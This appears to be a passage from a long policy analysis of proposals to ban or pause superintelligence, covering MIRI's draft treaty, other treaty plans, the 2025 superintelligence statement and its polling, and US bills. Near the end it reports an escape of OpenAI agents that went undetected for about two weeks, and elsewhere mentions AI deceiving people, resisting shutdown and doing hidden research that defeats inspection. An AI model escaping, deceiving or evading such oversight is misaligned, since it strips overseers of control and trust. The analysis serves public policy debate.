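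The number 16 comes from the training limits. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second. If training uses half of that capacity, 16 chips do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ per second. At that rate, the owner of a small unregistered cluster would reach 10²² FLOP, where training requires permission, in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ FLOP, where it is banned, in two years.

Hidden clusters are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100s and can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. On the same assumptions about speed, 100 hidden chips would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about four months, and 1,000 would do it in 12 days. Enforcing the limit would therefore depend heavily on sales records, police work and informants. The draft offers asylum to whistleblowers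 and their families.

New chips are easier to track because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors for AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Any AI chip factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop production.

Inspectors would also have to check what the registered chips were doing. They could watch power use and network traffic, or repeat some of the declared work to see whether they got the same result. They could replace the cables between chips with slower ones, because training needs much faster connections than inference does. If none of these methods gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

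Secure remote monitoring of chips might take two to five years to develop, so inspectors would work on site at first. Military and intelligence data centres could get less intrusive checks, which might persuade governments to sign. But rivals trust these sites least, and the lighter checks would leave the most doubt about them.

### Inspections and enforcement

A member that suspected a secret project in another country could request a challenge inspection, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours of the council's approval. But the council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection on its own soil. Scher and colleagues expect the two countries to gather intelligence on each other, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned with both. An American or Chinese violation might therefore be discovered without anyone having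 the legal power to inspect the site.

The draft would also authorise "protective actions" against a country that is trying to build superintelligence. Under its terms, governments should normally try sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council before they sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb a data centre. The attacker would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and members would agree not to retaliate.

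Countries outside the agreement could also be targets, on the ground that stopping superintelligence is self-defence. A treaty cannot take away the rights of a country that never signed it, so this provision does not answer the objection to the airstrikes proposed in Yudkowsky's op-ed.

The agreement has no end date. A country could leave with a year's notice, but only after giving up or permanently disabling its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.

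### Which research would become illegal?

The agreement restricts research that would significantly improve general-purpose AI or greatly reduce the computation needed to train it. It also covers ways to train a model across scattered sites outside the monitored facilities, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. The technical body would either prohibit each restricted activity or classify it as controlled, which means scientists could do it under supervision. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research.

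Each country would set penalties. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside former AI companies. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, though around 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences.

Much research would stay legal, including work on medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate models and robots for specific tasks, as long as it did not make AI more capable in general.

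One objection is that the ban threatens open science. Researchers publish so that others can check their work, and a student often cannot know whether an idea will make training much cheaper until someone has tried it. Two governments would also have the final say over what scientists in every member country could teach.

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but argue that a limit on computation cannot work without it. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a run that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would fall below the monitoring limit in a little over four years. Governments would then have to watch smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it were possible.

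Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the 2017 discovery that Yudkowsky and Soares cite, cut the computation required by a factor of about seven, according to the same estimate.

They find a precedent in American nuclear law. Since 1946, information about making atomic weapons has been legally secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. But the courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government dropped the best-known case, against a magazine that planned to publish the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb. The precedent is also weaker than it looks, because few people need to know how to build a bomb, while thousands of ordinary companies benefit from cheaper ways to train AI.

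Scher and colleagues are right that a lasting limit on computation needs some limit on research, but it is less clear that officials could keep the research ban narrow. They hope for negligible damage outside AI, but accept that the ban may have to be "somewhat broad" within it.

They also acknowledge that a government could abuse its power to monitor researchers. They think having no agreement would be more dangerous, because perhaps one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. Someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away has little reason to accept the risk from monitoring.

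### The earlier draft

MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanied Yudkowsky and Soares's book, has the same limits on computation and the same limit of 16 chips, twice the number that the book calls clearly safe. Many of its other provisions differ.

| Provision | Draft published with the book | November 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Council | 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council | The United States and China at first |
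| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | May begin if the agency has not responded after 30 days | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Training methods | No approved list | Only methods on the whitelist for runs above 10²² FLOP |
| AI research outside machine learning | All restricted | Restricted if it would bring superintelligence closer or undermine verification |
| Monitoring of researchers | Employment and whereabouts | Employment |
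| Challenge inspections | Majority vote of the council | Agreement of all council members |

The earlier draft is stricter about research and would make it harder for a great power to hide a project, because other countries could outvote that power. It is less strict about medium-sized training runs, though the agency could extend the 30 days by saying it needed more time.

The November version is probably easier for the American and Chinese governments to accept, since neither could be outvoted. Smaller countries have less reason to like it, because the council could amend the treaty without them, whereas MIRI's earlier version would give every member a vote in a yearly conference.

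### How new methods could defeat the limits

Scher and colleagues believed in late 2025 that their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, but they warned that new AI methods could make it less effective. They worried about inference scaling because a model that gets better answers by using more computation per question may not need a larger training run. They also wrote that the agreement would not be robust if someone developed a kind of AI that needed far fewer chips than today's models. Their research ban covers work on such AI, but a few people with ordinary computers could do it in secret.

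The agreement also depends on existing models being too weak to do much AI research. If they could do this research well, a company could make progress while appearing only to run an old model, and inspectors would have to examine what the model was working on. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models could not obviously do this. By July 2026, employees of frontier companies were asking for tools to pace automated AI research, so that judgement may be out of date.

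The drafters did not expect governments to adopt the full agreement soon, and proposed starting with smaller steps. The United States and China would first share information, then warn each other before large training runs. Neither step would stop any training. Limits would come only after both countries had tested ways to verify each other's compliance.

### Twenty years without superintelligence

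*A Narrow Path*, the 2024 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would have countries immediately pass laws strong enough to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Countries would then set up international institutions to stop rivalry between states from undoing those laws, and finally develop the science needed to build powerful AI that stays under human control. Miotti and colleagues say the measures should hold for 20 years, but they do not say that anyone may build superintelligence afterward.

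*A Narrow Path* also forbids AI systems from improving other AI systems. In the online discussion, one commenter thought this rule would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to be useful. The authors replied that it covers only "found systems", meaning AI systems that a computer finds through mathematical optimisation, rather than code that people write. Another reader asked whether that included ChatGPT. It almost certainly does, because training is a form of optimisation. The definition exempts ordinary software, but hardly any of the AI systems that people now find useful.

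Another commenter thought the plan's main weakness was its reliance on monitoring large data centres, because regulators cannot easily stop people from finding better algorithms that way. MIRI's research ban is meant to prevent such research.

ControlAI, the campaign group behind the plan, has since proposed something milder to legislators. In a brief for the United States, it proposes requiring a licence to train any model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The frontier run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which MIRI would forbid, could therefore go ahead if the developer met the safety requirements. In a version for other countries, ControlAI proposes turning national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, into regulators that issue such licences and prohibit certain dangerous capabilities.

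### A pause that waits for a finding of danger

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. All training could continue on the day the treaty took effect, but an international network of AI safety institutes would examine large models during development. If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government responsible would have to make sure the developer paused work on it. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and Scholefield et al. think it could work only if both the United States and China joined.

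The institutes would also choose how much training computation brings a model under the treaty. The limits in earlier proposals vary widely. Scholefield and colleagues found a range from 10²¹ FLOP, in a 2023 treaty proposal by Miotti and Akash Wasil, to 10²⁵, in PauseAI's proposal. An example in Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* sets the limit at 10²⁷, a thousand times the limit in MIRI's ban. In that example, the United States would pause larger training runs and encourage other countries to do the same, but might resume them if those countries refused.

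The institutes would test models from developers above the limit, and might demand a safety case. Accredited private auditors would check those developers' security and how they manage risk. Cloud companies would have to know who their customers were and report how much computation those customers used. Governments would look for hidden projects with much the same methods as in MIRI's plan, including customs records, satellite images and inspections.

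Unlike MIRI's agreement, this proposal would let developers keep training models that appear safe. Its weakness is that it relies entirely on tests to judge safety, and Britain's AI safety institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

Tests of a model's capabilities do not always prove that it is dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues cite Righetti, who points out that a model can answer hard biology questions and still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon. He suggests a controlled trial to measure whether non-experts could build one with the model's help. Such a trial might convince a government to order a pause, but the dangerous model would already exist by then, so Scher and colleagues refuse to wait for such evidence.

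Scholefield and colleagues also leave unclear what should happen when the tests are inconclusive. In one sentence they say that the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. In the next, they require a pause only if the institutes determine that the model does pose such a risk. If the institutes cannot tell, the developer has failed to convince them, but the treaty does not require it to pause.

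## What does the 2025 statement on superintelligence demand?

The demand that the Future of Life Institute published on October 22, 2025 is a single sentence of 30 words. MIRI's draft treaty, by comparison, has fifteen articles covering chips, inspections and research.

### One sentence, two conditions

In the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, the signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". They want it "not lifted before" two things exist:

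- "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably";
- "strong public buy-in".

Because the ban covers "development", a company could not build a superintelligence even solely for its own research. The phrase "not lifted before" makes scientific agreement and public approval each necessary for ending the ban, but not together sufficient. A government could still keep the ban after both conditions were met, for example because it feared the power that a superintelligence would give its owner.

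The institute named no law, computing threshold or enforcer and, unlike in 2023, did not say who should act. Governments must be the intended audience because only they can impose a prohibition, but an American statute, similar laws in many countries or a worldwide treaty would each fit the statement's wording.

The institute deliberately kept the statement short. It wanted to create "common knowledge" that a growing number of experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does too. A thousand scientists might each oppose superintelligence in private but keep quiet because they think their colleagues disagree. A public list of names can end that silence by showing them that others share their view.

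Fewer people would probably have signed a more detailed statement. Nate Soares, whose own plan is much stricter, signed even though he would have written a different statement, according to thezvi. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, signed because he found the sentence "basically common sense", and added that it was not a detailed policy proposal.

The narrow target may also reflect how the 2023 letter was received. In thezvi's view, that letter backfired because opponents spent years using it to mock anyone worried about advanced AI as wanting an immediate pause. The new wording did not entirely prevent this. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the 2025 statement a "Stop AI" letter, although he did not expect even human-level AI soon. If he is right about the timing, a ban on superintelligence alone would stop very little for years.

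### Who signed

The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell head the list of signatories. The conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck signed, as did Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama. Hardin also names Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff; Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland; Prince Harry and his wife Meghan; two evangelical leaders; and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI. Don Beyer, a Democratic member of Congress from Virginia, signed too.

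This coalition included allies of President Trump but not his administration. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* notes that Johnnie Moore, one of the evangelicals, was among Trump's earliest supporters. But Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had recently dismissed the "existential risk" from AI, and his AI adviser, David Sacks, had accused an Anthropic executive of "fear-mongering".

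Fortune (2025) reported more than 1,000 signatories at the launch, and Gizmodo more than 1,300 soon afterwards. By late October the total was 32,214, more than the institute's website shows for the 2023 letter. The new statement's website has since shown 71,390, including 5,000 people who signed through the campaign group Ekō. Most of the later signatures probably come from the general public, so the total is a better measure of the campaign's reach than of expert opinion.

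The signatories do not all expect the ban to end. Bengio wrote about how to "safely advance toward superintelligence", which he thinks requires AI systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people". The actor Stephen Fry thinks superintelligence would by definition be a power people "could neither understand nor control". If he is right, no evidence could satisfy the first condition. Moore called smarter-than-human machines immoral and "completely unnecessary".

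### Agreement that it "will be done safely"

The institute did not say which scientists have to agree. They could be AI researchers in general, specialists in AI safety, or scientists from every field that superintelligence might affect. It is also unclear what they have to agree about.

The signatories demand scientific agreement that superintelligence "will" be developed safely, not just that it "can" be. Surgeons may agree that heart transplants can be safe and still refuse to send a patient to a particular hospital. Similarly, scientists could agree that a method for building superintelligence works and still doubt that a certain company would follow it. Beyond the science, agreement about the project would depend on the company's managers, its security against spies and the pressure from its rivals, and AI researchers have no special expertise in some of these.

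Read literally, "will" sets a very high bar, because lifting a general prohibition would let everyone start. Suppose ten companies then begin, scientists are 99% confident that each will develop superintelligence safely, and the risks are independent. The chance that all ten do so is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, which leaves a one in ten chance of a disaster that few people would call safe. A government could instead approve one project at a time, but it would then be granting licences under a ban that stayed in force.

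"Safely and controllably" also contains two separate tests, because a superintelligence might keep people safe while ignoring their orders, or obey a dictator who used it to harm them. Obedience alone would not satisfy Bengio, who wants protection against malicious use as well as against AI that pursues the wrong aims.

### What the public has to approve

The second condition gives the public a veto even if every scientist is satisfied. People could refuse a safe superintelligence because they want to keep their jobs, or because they don't trust its owner. This partly answers the complaint that AI companies are imposing risks on people who never agreed to them. But the institute did not say how much support counts as "strong", or whether people in one country could approve a system that would affect all the others.

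One reader of thezvi's post asked whether any technology had ever met these two conditions, since people had panicked about everything from the printing press to mobile phones. Many people came to accept those technologies by using them. Nobody could try a banned superintelligence, so its supporters would have to win approval through predictions alone. That is a much harder test than most inventions have faced, but it is easier to justify for a technology that people might not be able to withdraw.

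The public is far from approving of superhuman AI, according to the institute's own figures. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (Bryson Gillette, 2025) surveyed 2,000 US adults online between September 29 and October 5. Respondents read that superhuman AI would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". They also read that its supporters promise enormous benefits, that its critics warn of extreme risks, and that many researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks.

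The best-known result is that 64% did not want superhuman AI developed under current conditions. Transformer reports that this figure combines the 30% who thought nobody should ever develop it with the 34% who would allow it only after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe. Only the 34% clearly share the signatories' position that a ban should have a condition for lifting it. The two groups would agree on a ban today but might well disagree later about whether to end it.

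The institute's other headline figure is that only 5% support the "status quo" of fast, unregulated development, meaning they wanted the technology "as quickly as possible". Tegmark concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". Bryson Gillette also counts those who would leave the technology to "normal business processes", which brings the share "bought in" to development under current conditions to 16%. That figure is a fairer measure of support for the status quo. Tegmark's 95% includes the people who chose normal business processes, another 16% whose views were ambiguous, and anyone who was unsure.

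People who knew more about what AI can do were more cautious. Among those who scored high on a quiz about AI's abilities, 72% were not "bought in" on superhuman AI, compared with 49% of those who scored low. But people scored higher if they knew that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so the score partly measures awareness of the dangers. People who called themselves advanced or expert users of AI, however, were more open to development.

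### How support changes with the question

Polls about the 2023 letter found majorities for a pause too. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, repeated a YouGov question with more neutral wording. In one version of the question, YouGov had told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, whereas Rethink Priorities wrote only that "some" had and added that other leaders disagreed.

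| Poll | Sample | Proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | US adults | A pause on certain kinds of AI development | 58–61% | 19–23% |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 2,444 US adults | A pause on certain kinds of AI research | 51% | 25% |
| Bryson Gillette, September–October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | No superhuman AI, or none until people can control it and make it safe | 64% | 16% |
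| Future of Life Institute, February 2026 | 1,004 likely US voters | A ban on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus and strong public support | 69% | 9% |

Rethink Priorities thinks its wording may explain why it found less support than YouGov. The opposing view in that wording is probably not the whole reason, because YouGov also included one in one of its versions and still found 60% in favour. The two pollsters also surveyed different groups of people.

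The 51% and 69% figures measure support for different proposals, so the rise between them is not a trend. A pause in 2023 would have stopped work already under way, whereas a ban on superintelligence concerns something most respondents have never seen. In the 2026 survey, described in the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), voters rated their agreement with a list of principles, and people tend to agree with statements pollsters put to them, whatever the subject. The ban had the lowest support of any single principle in the institute's summary, while 83% agreed that operators must be able to shut down powerful AI systems promptly.

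In the 2025 survey, 52% of people who work in AI supported unrestricted development, but slow, heavily regulated development was the most popular approach in the same group, so some of them must have supported both, even though the two conflict. A separate question in that survey found that 64% of all adults favoured an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until someone proves it safe, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The figure for superhuman AI is also 64%, by coincidence, but an immediate pause would stop far more.

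Support may also be shallow. In 2023, 72% of adults told Rethink Priorities that they worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives, and 48% expected it to do more good than harm. The researchers warned that questions on an unfamiliar subject can produce "pseudo-opinions". Majorities favored some kind of halt under every wording in the table, which is decent evidence that many Americans lean that way, but weaker evidence that they would support a particular law after hearing its drawbacks.

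### A ban that does nothing, or one that does too much

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argued that any concrete version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". He argued that if countries did not coordinate, someone would build superintelligence soon after it became possible, and the ban would have achieved nothing. He thought coordination would create a worldwide authority with too much power.

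Ball expanded on this in a debate with Tegmark, which Shapira published as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. Ball expected any legal definition of superintelligence to cover things people would want. He imagined a system that had largely solved mathematics, sped up several sciences and outperformed every lawyer and programmer. He thought such a system would probably exist by about 2030 without posing the dangers that Tegmark fears. He suspected that legislators would in practice draw an arbitrary line a model or two ahead of the newest one, so they might allow GPT-6 and ban GPT-7.

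Ball also shared the worry that a halt would block the research needed to end it, since testing a superintelligence's safety would require building at least large parts of one. Under a ban, only an approved group could do this, so it would have a monopoly. That group might be "a global governmental cartel", and governments already have armies and police. Ball called this arrangement the "worst possible way to build superintelligence", according to the Marketing AI Institute.

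MIRI's draft treaty, published a month after the statement, gives some support to this fear because it would let the American and Chinese governments decide what AI research may be published in every member country. But it would not let the two governments build a superintelligence themselves. The cartel Ball warns of would arise only if the ban exempted official projects, and the signatories did not ask for an exemption.

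Tegmark replied that the law would not need to define superintelligence. Companies would have to show an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a powerful system would not cause certain harms, such as helping terrorists to make biological weapons or overthrowing the government. He gave the example of thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. A rule against drugs that cause missing limbs would have been a poor response, because the next drug might damage the kidneys instead, so regulators ask for evidence about all of a drug's side effects. Tegmark wrongly said that thalidomide had harmed more than 100,000 American babies. The FDA had refused to approve the drug, and most of the roughly 10,000 injured children lived in other countries. The true history supports his argument better, because the FDA prevented harm by waiting for evidence.

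Ball pointed out that this was a licensing system rather than a ban, and Tegmark did not dispute it. Tegmark's agency would examine any system that credible experts thought could cause harm, so it could delay many products that a ban on superintelligence would not affect. Ball also expected industries and professions to press the agency to forbid job losses, which would turn a rule against catastrophe into a way to block competition. Tegmark's approach avoids defining superintelligence, but someone would still have to decide which harms count.

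The two men disagreed more about risk than about law. When Ball said that a reckless company would be liable, Tegmark asked, "Who do they pay if we're all extinct?" Ball conceded that lawsuits are a poor remedy for the worst disasters and would not help in the case of extinction, but he had seen no persuasive account of how AI would cause it. He preferred narrower measures against cyberattacks and biological weapons.

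### Agree first, write the law later

Several signatories answered Ball by defending the statement's vagueness. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued that people can establish that they share a goal before working out specific plans. He also asked why the outcome Ball feared would be worse than doing nothing. Tegmark pointed out that campaigners called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". thezvi did not accept that the only choices were to build superintelligence at the first opportunity or to create an all-powerful world body.

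Ball replied that a ban on child labour is far easier to put into practice. It also protected the children in a country that adopted it, whatever the country's neighbours did, whereas a country that banned superintelligence alone would still be exposed to one built abroad. The comparison is a good defence of signing a general statement, but it leaves open Ball's question about who would enforce a worldwide ban.

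Kokotajlo suspected that the conditions were a compromise meant to win over people like Ball, though Ball objected to them more than to a permanent ban. But without the conditions, the statement could have lost signatories such as Bengio and Russell, who want a way to proceed safely.

### Who has repeated the demand

In March 2026 a broad coalition released 33 principles that repeat the demand with small changes. Hardin (2026), in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, reports that coalition members drafted the text in several workshops and approved it in New Orleans. The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) would prohibit developing superintelligence until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that "it can be done safely and controllably".

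The change from "will" to "can" makes the first condition easier to meet, since scientists would only have to agree that a safe way exists. "Until" suggests the ban should end once both conditions hold, whereas "not lifted before" left that open. The drafters may not have intended either difference. The signatories endorse only "the spirit" of the principles, so the exact words matter less than they would in a law.

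Another principle in the Declaration is stricter than the 2025 statement. It says AI systems must not be designed so that they can copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. It sets no conditions for lifting this prohibition, which could cover systems well short of superintelligence.

The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and PauseAI endorsed the Declaration. Roman Yampolskiy, who argues that people can never fully control a superintelligence, also endorsed it. If he is right, scientists could never honestly reach the consensus that would end the ban.

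Others have turned the demand into proposals for governments. In a commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, a signatory of the 2025 statement proposes that Britain ban superintelligence domestically and then build a coalition for a global ban. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI calls for a treaty in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026). In September 2026 he wrote in TIME that governments should act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". The article's headline, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, is more urgent than the 2025 sentence and omits both of its conditions.

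That month, more than 70 members of the British Parliament asked Andy Burnham's government to support a ban on superintelligence proposed by the MP Alex Sobel. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, as Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

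## What would the bills proposed in the US Congress stop?

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI. Sanders had introduced a bill in March to stop the construction of AI data centres. Neither bill has become law.

### A halt to construction

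Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the Senate on March 25. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced it with him and was expected to introduce a matching bill in the House, according to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Introduces Bill to Pause AI Data Center Construction*. The bill would ban anyone from starting or continuing to build an AI data centre, or upgrading an existing one, from the day it became law.

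A site counts as an AI data centre if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a term the bill does not define. It also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling for its hardware or the equipment to supply 20 kilowatts to a single server rack. This second test does not depend on AI use, so it could cover a large scientific supercomputer.

The Secretary of Energy could inspect sites, issue subpoenas and make future permits depend on compliance. The bill contains no fines or prison terms.

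The Commerce Department would also have to block exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for large-scale AI to any country without comparable safeguards. The sponsors want the ban to prevent a global race, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). But the United States would not have those safeguards itself when the ban began. The ban has no end date, and the clause for ending the moratorium does not mention the ban.

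### What existing data centres could still do

The moratorium would not stop any training run, research project or product release. An H100 chip needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so a 20-megawatt site can run about 14,000 of them. If each chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, as in the earlier examples, the site would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over eight days. Many existing sites are much larger. AI companies could therefore keep training models of the size that Sanders and Casar later proposed to pause.

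The effect would grow over time, because companies that could not add chips would have to choose between training new models and serving more customers. Better algorithms would offset some of this. If they cut the computation needed by two-thirds each year, the estimate MIRI used for its draft treaty, the same chips could do the work of nine times as many after two years. It is also unclear whether replacing a worn-out chip with a newer model would be an illegal upgrade. Replacing whole racks probably would be, since the bill counts server racks as part of the data centre.

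So the moratorium would slow frontier AI rather than stop it. Sanders's office called it both a "reasonable pause" and a way to slow development until democracy could catch up. One practical advantage is that inspectors can find a half-built data centre far more easily than a forbidden training run.

Stopping data centres is also popular. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed AI data centres in their area, and reports that voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting them in the November midterms. Sanders called this "an unmistakable message". But people can oppose a noisy data centre nearby without wanting AI development to stop, so these votes are weak evidence of support for his wider aims.

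### What would let construction resume

Construction could resume only after Congress had passed one or more laws to ensure that:

- the federal government reviews AI products before release and approves only those that are safe and effective;
- workers share in the economic gains, with policies to prevent AI from displacing them;
- new data centres do not raise consumers' electricity bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment;
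- affected communities can reject a data centre;
- new data centres receive no government subsidies and create union jobs.

One of these laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium. No agency or panel of scientists could lift it, and it would not expire on its own. However, the conditions would not bind a later Congress, which could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of them.

The bill quotes the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter and 2025 statement in support, but most of the bill's conditions concern jobs, electricity and the environment. A developer that could prove its models were safe would still have to wait for Congress to settle those matters. Only the product review deals with threats to "the future of humanity", and it would not cover models a company uses only internally.

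### One bill with a ban and a pause

The escape of OpenAI's agents in July was a main reason for the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar announced on September 3. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, says that more than 1,000 agents took part and that OpenAI needed almost two weeks to discover the breach. The office also quoted promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to halt or delay work that outran their safeguards, and complained that none of the companies had taken "meaningful steps" to keep those promises. The complaint overlooks the training pause that Altman reported after the escape, but that pause was voluntary and OpenAI could end it at any time.

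The bill would forbid anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence, which it defines by either the breadth of a system's abilities or its capacity to disempower humanity. The ban has no end date and no condition for lifting it.

The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). It would begin at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Companies would also have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it, according to *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (Roll Call, 2026).

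This resembles the "regulatory" pause from the 2023 debate among people worried about AI. It should be easier to end than PauseAI's pause, because the department would only have to write its rules and hire its staff, and nobody would have to show that frontier AI in general was safe.

Setting up a Department of Artificial Intelligence could take years. When Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002, most of it was in place by the following March, but it consisted largely of existing agencies with their own staff and rules. The AI department would have to compete for experts with some of the richest companies in the world.

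### Why the two end points matter to a developer

If the bill became law while a company was halfway through a training run of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the company would have to stop. It could apply to finish the run once the department opened, so it would have good reason to keep the half-trained weights and the staff. The delay might cost a great deal, but the project would still be worth something. A company trying to build superintelligence could not apply to continue and would have to abandon the project unless Congress changed the law.

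The pause is also easier to obey than the ban, because a developer only has to keep each training run below 10²⁵ FLOP. Once the pause ends, the developer has to judge whether a planned model might turn out to be superintelligent, which no calculation can settle before training. A company could follow a plan that the department had approved and still have to destroy the resulting model.

Casar also highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call. These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify the system's own functions. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign, which might lead to more tests or further training, but a ban would make the model illegal. Existing chatbots have deceived people in experiments, so a strict ban on deceptive systems could prohibit models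 that would otherwise return when the pause ended.

Sanders and Casar would have the department monitor frontier systems at every stage. It would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown or launching unauthorised cyberattacks, and the destruction of any superintelligence. A board of AI experts would advise the department.

Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which Common Dreams explains as losing the right to do business. The two sponsors compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. According to their summary, the penalties cover attempts and apply to breaches of both the pause and the ban. An engineer who deliberately trained a model slightly over the limit during the pause could therefore face the same maximum sentence as someone who tried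 to build a superintelligence.

### Would the bills sacrifice medical progress?

Critics commonly object that stopping advanced AI would deprive people of new medicines and economic growth. Sanders expected critics to call him "anti-innovation", but said he would "rather be safe than sorry", according to Giella. He also said that AI under democratic control could benefit healthcare and scientific research (Faisal, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a National Emergency*). Casar told reporters that the September bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible "medical breakthroughs".

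The strength of this answer depends on which systems produce the breakthroughs. Many specialised tools would be unaffected. For example, ESM3, a large protein model released in 2024, took about 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a tenth of the bill's limit. But general-purpose frontier models also help with research, and the pause would hold back their successors.

The objection is more serious for the ban than for the pause. A two-year pause might delay a treatment by two years, while a permanent ban would rule out any treatment that only a superintelligence could discover. To answer the objection, Sanders and Casar need to argue that weaker AI can deliver most of the medical benefits, or that the danger of superintelligence outweighs the benefits lost.

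The March bill would immediately close half-finished construction sites, and it has no exception for data centres that serve hospitals or medical researchers.

Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, said that the sponsors of the September bill "deserve credit" for taking superintelligence seriously but that "a more measured approach is necessary". Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). One of them, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, thought a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future", although the bill's ban would be permanent.

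### Could the United States pause alone?

The objection about China is probably harder for the sponsors to answer, because the September bill's domestic pause would begin without waiting for any other country. The bill would also make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, with help from allies and export controls. The new department would work on these agreements with the State Department.

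Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory pause without an international agreement. Scher and colleagues at MIRI estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States stopped alone. On that estimate, the United States would lose its lead if the new department took a year to open. Export controls might slow Chinese companies, but the sponsors have not shown that the controls would slow them enough.

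Sanders urged President Trump to negotiate limits on AI with President Xi Jinping of China, including a ban on superintelligence. That week Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". The bill would therefore depend on Trump to seek the agreements that would make a domestic pause less risky, even though he had just rejected its aim.

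### Did Sanders introduce the September bill?

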